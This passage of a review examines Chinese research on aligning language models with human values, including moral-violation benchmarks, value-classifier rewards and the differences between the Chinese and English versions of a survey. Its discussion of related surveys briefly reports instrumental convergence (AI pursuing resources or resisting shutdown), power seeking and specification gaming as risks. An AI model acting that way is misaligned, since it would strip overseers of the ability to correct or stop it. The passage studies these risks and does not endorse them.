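Duan and colleagues produced 2,397 prompts for 522 principles, sorted by the five moral foundations. They collected ten completions per prompt from each of 27 models and scored them with a classifier whose F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) was 90.23 out of 100. Most models did badly. On a measure of how often completions broke the principles, LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 77.73 and the much smaller, unaligned LLaMA-7B scored 76.85. ChatGPT did best, ahead of GPT-4. Four models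 also took a moral judgement test and the moral questionnaire, and they generally looked best on the judgement test and worst on the generated stories.

This supports the distinction between judging and acting, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. DeNEVIL searches for prompts that provoke violations, which a questionnaire doesn't do, so its scores should be lower. The completions are also fiction, and a model that writes about a character breaking a promise has not broken one itself. Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than ChatGPT partly because it wrote more elaborate stories, with more room for wrongdoing, which would mean that the test partly measures storytelling.

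They also developed VILMO, a plug-in method in which a fine-tuned model writes a moral instruction for each prompt. It reduced ChatGPT's violation score on the test prompts from 70.07 to 57.58, only slightly below the 58.28 from having ChatGPT criticise its own answers. The completions became less varied and less coherent, a small alignment tax.

DeNEVIL carries out the survey's proposal to test moral action but does not address learning values from users. Its principles come from existing datasets and mostly reflect English-speaking environments. It applies them one at a time, so it does not show what models do when principles conflict.

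### Value FULCRA: a map of ten values

Yi and Xie had passed over Schwartz's theory of basic values for their own test, but the group soon changed course. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Value FULCRA*, work first released in 2023, used all ten of Schwartz's values:

| Higher-order group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
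| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status and control) |
| Between the two groups above | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others); tradition (respect for custom and religion) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you); universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) |

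Yao and colleagues labelled about 20,000 model responses on each of ten values, using +1 if the response supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. For example, one response to a question about how much hitmen cost included a warning that hiring a hitman is illegal and an offer of help, which supports conformity, security and benevolence. Another response listed prices, which supports achievement but opposes conformity and security. GPT-4 labelled each response using five different prompts, and people with psychology degrees corrected the labels that varied most.

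The researchers then trained a classifier on some of these labels, which was 87.0 percent accurate, and used it as a reward model. Their method, BaseAlign, sets a target for all ten values and rewards a response for being close to it. In the main experiment, the target was +1 for security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement, and 0 for the rest. BaseAlign measures closeness with Hamming distance, which normally counts the positions where two lists differ. By that measure, the warning about hitmen is two steps from the target and the price list is four. But a response that opposes security is penalized no more than one unrelated to it, since either counts as one mismatch.

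BaseAlign made Alpaca-7B, a small open model, more harmless than standard RLHF did with the same training responses, and reduced its helpfulness less. It performed about as well as RLHF trained on five times as much data. Yao and colleagues also derived targets for three countries from the European Social Survey. The model's distance from the British target fell from 3.298 to 2.243, from the French one from 3.384 to 2.519, and from the Dutch one from 3.169 to 2.408. The classifier that gave the rewards also measured these distances, the same weakness as in the 2023 proposal. The harmlessness result is more convincing because GPT-4, human raters and a separate reward model also assessed the responses.

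Value FULCRA carries out the survey's plan to use a value classifier as a reward model. It also makes pluralism practical, because developers can change the target without retraining the classifier. But it drops the fixed principles that were supposed to override local values. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could set a malicious target, and nothing in BaseAlign would prevent this.

### From a universal framework to many values

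*On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) replaces the five kinds of method with three: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, and alignment at inference time, which covers prompting and correcting outputs. It treats supervised fine-tuning as a serious alternative to RLHF, partly because of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Its list of obstacles adds specification gaming, where a system exploits a flawed proxy goal, and no longer lists evaluation separately.

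Wang and colleagues also changed the definition of alignment. A model is aligned with a person if, whenever the person prefers one action to another, the model does too. Suppose people value a fair answer at 0.6 and an unfair one at 0.2, while a model values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The order is the same, so the model is aligned even though it favors fairness more strongly than people do. They also offer a stricter version based on absolute differences. The average difference here is 0.2, so under that version the model is again penalized for favoring fairness more strongly. They do not mention equilibrium alignment, though they repeat the survey's hope that models will go from avoiding harm to intending good.

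The group returned to the classifier with CLAVE, published at NeurIPS 2024. Large commercial models recognise a value in many different wordings but are biased towards common values, while small fine-tuned models adapt to unusual value systems but miss subtle expressions. CLAVE combines the two. A large model identifies a general idea in the text, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a small fine-tuned model decides which value it reflects, in this case achievement. The group was directly attempting something like the generality and pluralism that Yi and Xie wanted. The general ideas are in plain language, which should also make the judgements easier to check. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models' values, uses CLAVE to judge open-ended answers.

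The other 2025 papers on Microsoft's list cover tests that evolve as models do, better value principles, the unintended harms of value-aligned models, and alignment that users can steer towards different values. The paper on steerable alignment, from NeurIPS 2025, is the most recent on the list. The project's researchers now ask how to align AI with "diverse and evolving human values", whereas the survey called for one universal framework. They also ask which values best reduce harm and satisfy users. These questions concern consequences that researchers can study by experiment, which is a very different approach from adapting a rule from Kant.

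## What Chinese readers were given, and how the English papers differ

Yi and Xie wrote the survey for Chinese computer scientists and link their rules for AI to the Chinese classics as well as to Kant. The English version of October 2023 leaves out the classical parallels to F1, F2, fairness and truthfulness. Yi, Xie and two new co-authors also reworded F1 and F2, corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

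### Kant and the Chinese classics

The Chinese text draws four parallels in its discussion of the AI categorical imperative:

- F1, under which AI acts only on principles that humans can will to be universal laws for AI, expresses the Confucian rule 己所不欲，勿施于人: do not do to others what you would not want done to you.
- F2, under which AI treats humans as ends, matches 以人为本, "people are the root", from the *Guanzi* (管子), a collection of ancient political writings.
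- Fairness is the traditional virtue *yi* (义), usually translated as "righteousness".
- Truthfulness is the Confucian virtue *xin* (信), or trustworthiness.

None of these is an exact match. The Confucian rule requires people to imagine themselves on the receiving end, whereas under F1 people make rules for machines without putting themselves in the machines' place. For example, people may want every AI system to accept being switched off, but they wouldn't accept the same rule for themselves. Kant also rejected the Latin counterpart of the Confucian rule as a substitute for his own principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who sentences him.

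The passage in the *Guanzi* is advice to a ruler who wants to dominate other states. He should put the people first because the state is secure when they are in good order. That makes the people's welfare at least partly a means to power, which is hard to reconcile with F2. Chinese readers would also know the phrase as a Communist Party slogan from the 2000s.

*Xin* is fairly close to truthfulness, although it is more about keeping one's word. *Yi* is further from fairness, by which Yi and Xie mean that a model should not discriminate between groups. *Yi* is about doing what is fitting, which can mean treating a parent differently from a stranger. *Li* (礼), or ritual propriety, would have been a harder test for the framework, because its requirements depend on rank and occasion, whereas the AI categorical imperative requires AI to follow its rules in all circumstances.

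Yi and Xie conclude that their test can assess both universal values and traditional Chinese ones. The English version replaces these with "a variety of norms". The Chinese claim is more ambitious, but the examples do little to support it. Yi and Xie argue for fairness and truthfulness in the ordinary modern sense and attach the Chinese names *yi* and *xin*. Neither argument depends on these terms, so the English version could drop them and keep the arguments.

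The classics matter more in the discussion of moral judgement and moral action. Besides the line from the *Book of Documents* about knowing being easy and acting hard, Yi and Xie use the phrase 知行合一, "the unity of knowledge and action", from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. According to the *Book of Documents*, a person can know what is right and still fail to do it, but Wang thought that people who fail to act on what they know do not yet really know it. In his view, a model that answers moral questions correctly but behaves badly has not understood morality. Yi and Xie test judgement and action separately, which makes more sense under the older view.

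### What changed in the English version

The most important changes are to the two rules. In Chinese, F1 allows AI to act on principles that humans *can* will to be universal laws, whereas in English a majority of humans must *require* the principle. Kant's test is about what is permissible, and nobody demands most permissible principles. Read literally, the English F1 would forbid a model from answering people in their own language unless most humans required it.

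The English version of F2 improves on the Chinese by restoring Kant's word "merely". The Chinese wording rules out treating humans as means at all, but people use one another as means all the time, for instance when they buy bread from a baker. Kant objected only to treating people *merely* as means.

Other differences are smaller:

| Passage | Chinese text | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of a big model | Ten billion parameters | Tens of billions of parameters |
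| Examples of multimodal models | DALL-E 2, PaLM-E and China's WuDao WenLan | DALL-E 2 and PaLM-E |
| Source given for US guidance on regulating AI | A White House memo on access to federally funded research | The guidance itself |
| Theory whose drawbacks the authors discuss | Deontology | Normative ethics |
| Support for the claim that SFT and RLHF raise moral scores | Two comparisons between models | No specific comparisons |
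| Size of the small model that beat GPT-3 at moral judgement | 770 million parameters | 7.7 billion parameters |
| What the paper is a step towards | General AI that conforms to human morality | Ethically aligned AI |

The English version corrects the American citation but makes a new mistake about deontology. Normative ethics also includes virtue ethics and utilitarianism, and the listed drawbacks, such as judging people by motives nobody can observe, do not apply to utilitarianism.

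The English version gives the small model, T5-Large, "7.7B" parameters, while the Chinese text gives 7.7亿, or 770 million. The error probably comes from the Chinese unit 亿, which means a hundred million. It weakens the example because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, appears to be only about 23 times as large as T5-Large, when it is about 227 times as large.

The formula for the last stage of RLHF also changed. Leaving out the term that preserves ordinary language skills, the Chinese text has the model maximise the average of

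r(x, y) − β log [P_RL(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for an answer y to a prompt x, and the second part penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier version. The English version replaces r(x, y) with log σ(r(x, y)), where σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)). Long Ouyang and colleagues, whose method both texts describe, use the plain reward, so the Chinese formula is right.

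The two formulas reward improvement differently. With the plain reward, raising an answer's score by one point is worth the same wherever it starts. With the English formula, raising it from 0 to 1 is worth about 0.38, but raising it from 4 to 5 is worth only about 0.01. Training would therefore do little to improve an answer that was already good, and the penalty for drifting would matter relatively more.

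The function log σ belongs in the previous stage, where developers train the reward model on the *difference* between two scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so this training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. A shift in that level doesn't change which answers are best under the Chinese formula, but it would change what the model learns under the English one.

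The English version also adds some credits. It cites the Delphi paper as the inspiration for equilibrium alignment, while the Chinese text cites that paper only for other points, such as GPT-3's poor moral judgement. It adds citations to books on justice, virtue and care where it pairs harms with moral ideas, and refers readers to another survey by the same group for a full account of alignment goals and datasets.

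### The goals survey

That survey is Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, which appeared in August 2023, the same month as the Chinese paper. It asks what developers should align models with, and sorts existing work into three levels:

| Level | What the model should do | Where the training target comes from | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
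| Human instructions | Complete the tasks people give it | Collections of instructions with correct outputs | Benchmarks with known answers; strong models that compare two responses |
| Human preferences | Complete tasks in ways people like | Example answers, human rankings, or feedback from other models | Benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and toxicity; human raters; reward model scores |
| Human values | Act on stated principles for everyone's benefit | Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness; social norms; theories of basic values | Safety tests, moral scenarios and value questionnaires; value classifiers |

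Yao and colleagues present the levels as a progression from surface behaviour to "intrinsic" values. Instruction datasets grew from 61 tasks in Natural Instructions to 1,991 in OPT-IML Bench, but no collection can cover everything people might ask for. Preferences show which answers people like, but not why. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a rude one, for example, the model may learn to be polite without learning what it should refuse. Raters also contradict one another, so a model may behave differently on similar questions. Yao and colleagues hope that explicit principles will generalise better and give more consistent results.

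The levels overlap more than this suggests. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, appears under preferences, while honesty appears under values. Both levels use reward models trained on the same set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even at the level of values, many developers turn the principles back into examples of good behaviour. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about Constitutional AI, whose final model learns from the revised answers rather than directly from the principles.

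Yao and colleagues want a value system that is scientific, comprehensive, stable in extreme cases and supported by practical evidence. They argue that social norms are often "rules of thumb" for particular situations, and that nobody can write one for every case. "Helpful, honest and harmless" is general enough, but they say it doesn't consistently settle which of the three takes priority when they conflict, and a small number of researchers decide what the words mean in practice. They think Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory are promising because social scientists have already tested them, though researchers still need to work out how to adapt them to AI.

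The evidence they cite mostly describes people, however, and even a good description of what people value doesn't settle what a model should value. Schwartz's list, for example, includes power and hedonism. His theory predicts which values tend to conflict but doesn't establish which should take priority, the same gap that Yao and colleagues find in "helpful, honest and harmless". Somebody still has to choose the priorities, as the group did when it set target values for Value FULCRA. The goals survey also notes that nobody had investigated how Schwartz's values relate to the risks of big models, or whether questionnaires written for people are usable on such models.

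The two surveys overlap little. The goals survey by Yao and colleagues covers goals, datasets and benchmarks, and only briefly describes training methods. The Chinese paper covers ethics guidelines, the adaptation of Kant, the questionnaire results, training methods and its own proposal. Oddly, neither the Chinese paper nor the English version's review of methods mentions direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF that the goals survey already includes.

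Both papers introduce big models through scaling laws, emergent abilities and risks that grow with model size. Both propose evaluating first whether models understand values, then whether they recognise moral problems, and finally whether they act well. The goals survey recommends training targets that are generalisable, stable and interpretable, and Yi and Xie want two of these properties, among others, in their classifier.

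The goals survey recommends both moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of values, whereas Yi and Xie used only moral foundations theory for their test. The Chinese paper and its English version list 11 values in Schwartz's theory, while the goals survey lists 10, the number in the standard version.

### Other surveys in Chinese

Yan Teng, Guoyu Wang and Yingchun Wang reviewed these problems in Chinese before Yi and Xie did. Their article on the ethics and governance of general models appeared in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Yi and Xie cite it, along with an American report on foundation models, for their five classes of harm, most of which people were already worried about in 2022.

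Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University instead opens his 2023 Chinese survey (English title *Large Language Model Alignment*) with two arguments about advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system will not automatically be kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Xiong concludes that developers must combine intelligence (智) with goodness (善), and warns that research on goodness is lagging behind.

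In *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) at Peking University raise catastrophe even earlier. They quote the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then set out four goals for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They divide the field into forward alignment, which covers training systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which covers checking and governing the results.

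Yi and Xie could have started there too, since the extinction statement came out about a month before they submitted their paper. But loss of control is not one of their five classes of harm. They mention power seeking in passing and list the supervision of models that outperform people last among their seven obstacles. Their formula includes "catastrophic collapse", but by that they mean the result of giving AI a bad rule or failing to give it a good one. They don't discuss a capable system that understands the rules and works against them.

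Ji and colleagues treat ethicality as one of four goals, while Yi and Xie make moral values the goal and treat robustness and explainability as technical matters. Yi and Xie would presumably object that the Peking University list mixes values with applied principles, as they did with many ethics guidelines. But including robustness helps readers remember that a model can have excellent values in testing and still behave badly in an unfamiliar situation.

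### Readers and influence

There is little evidence of how much influence the Chinese paper had. The journal's English page for Yi and Xie lists 2,558 views and 777 downloads, but its citation field is blank, which doesn't mean the paper has never been cited. The page is also little help in finding similar work, since nine of its ten "related articles" are about computer caches.

Two later Chinese articles on closely related subjects do not cite the 2023 survey. Jin and Liu (2025), in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that psychology can improve value alignment, and propose a single "moral cognitive space" that could hold diverse human values. They cite Wiener, Gabriel, Schwartz and the Delphi project, which also appear in the survey, so the similarities probably come from a shared literature and are weak evidence that Jin and Liu had read the survey.

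The second article comes closer to equilibrium alignment. In *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapt the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to language models. Developers would first impose absolute limits with fixed rules and penalties, then train the model in more flexible moral judgement. They could also swap in different ethical knowledge for different regions. Like Yi and Xie, Zhang, Xu and colleagues combine fixed principles with learned values and do not test the full framework.

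In *Research on value alignment mechanism of large language models*, the management researchers Cheng, Chen and Yan (2025) criticize earlier work for focusing on social norms and neglecting whether a model does what its users need. They want companies to judge models on both. A hiring model that is fair but cannot identify a good candidate would fail their test, whereas Yi and Xie would count that inability as a loss of performance.

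Other Chinese researchers have studied the gap between what models say and what they do. The Chinese title of *From discourse to behavior* (2025) borrows Confucius's advice to listen to people's words and watch their actions. In one experiment, Lü, Li and colleagues had the Chinese company DeepSeek's image model produce 100 pictures for each of China's 31 provincial-level regions, then used face recognition software to estimate the ages of the people in them. After adjusting for the real age of each region's workforce, they found that people pictured for a region as rich as Beijing looked about 15 years younger than those for one as rich as Guizhou. A questionnaire could easily miss this kind of bias, so the experiment supports Yi and Xie's case for testing behaviour directly.

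The Chinese Values Corpus, a 2025 project built on Chinese core values, is a rival to the proposed universal framework. Developers could combine the two by using the universal principles as fixed limits and the Chinese values as the local layer that equilibrium alignment allows, but only where the principles and values agree. Yi and Xie say that a rule needs the support of most people, and a value that is popular in China might not have majority support worldwide. They don't explain what developers should do in that case.

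Yi and Xie's term for "universal" is 普适, which means "applicable everywhere". The more familiar Chinese phrase for "universal values", 普世价值, is politically sensitive. An internal Communist Party document from 2013 listed the promotion of such values among the ideas that officials should resist. Yi and Xie do not say whether this sensitivity influenced their choice. Both 普适 and 普世 become "universal" in English, so readers of the English version cannot see the difference.
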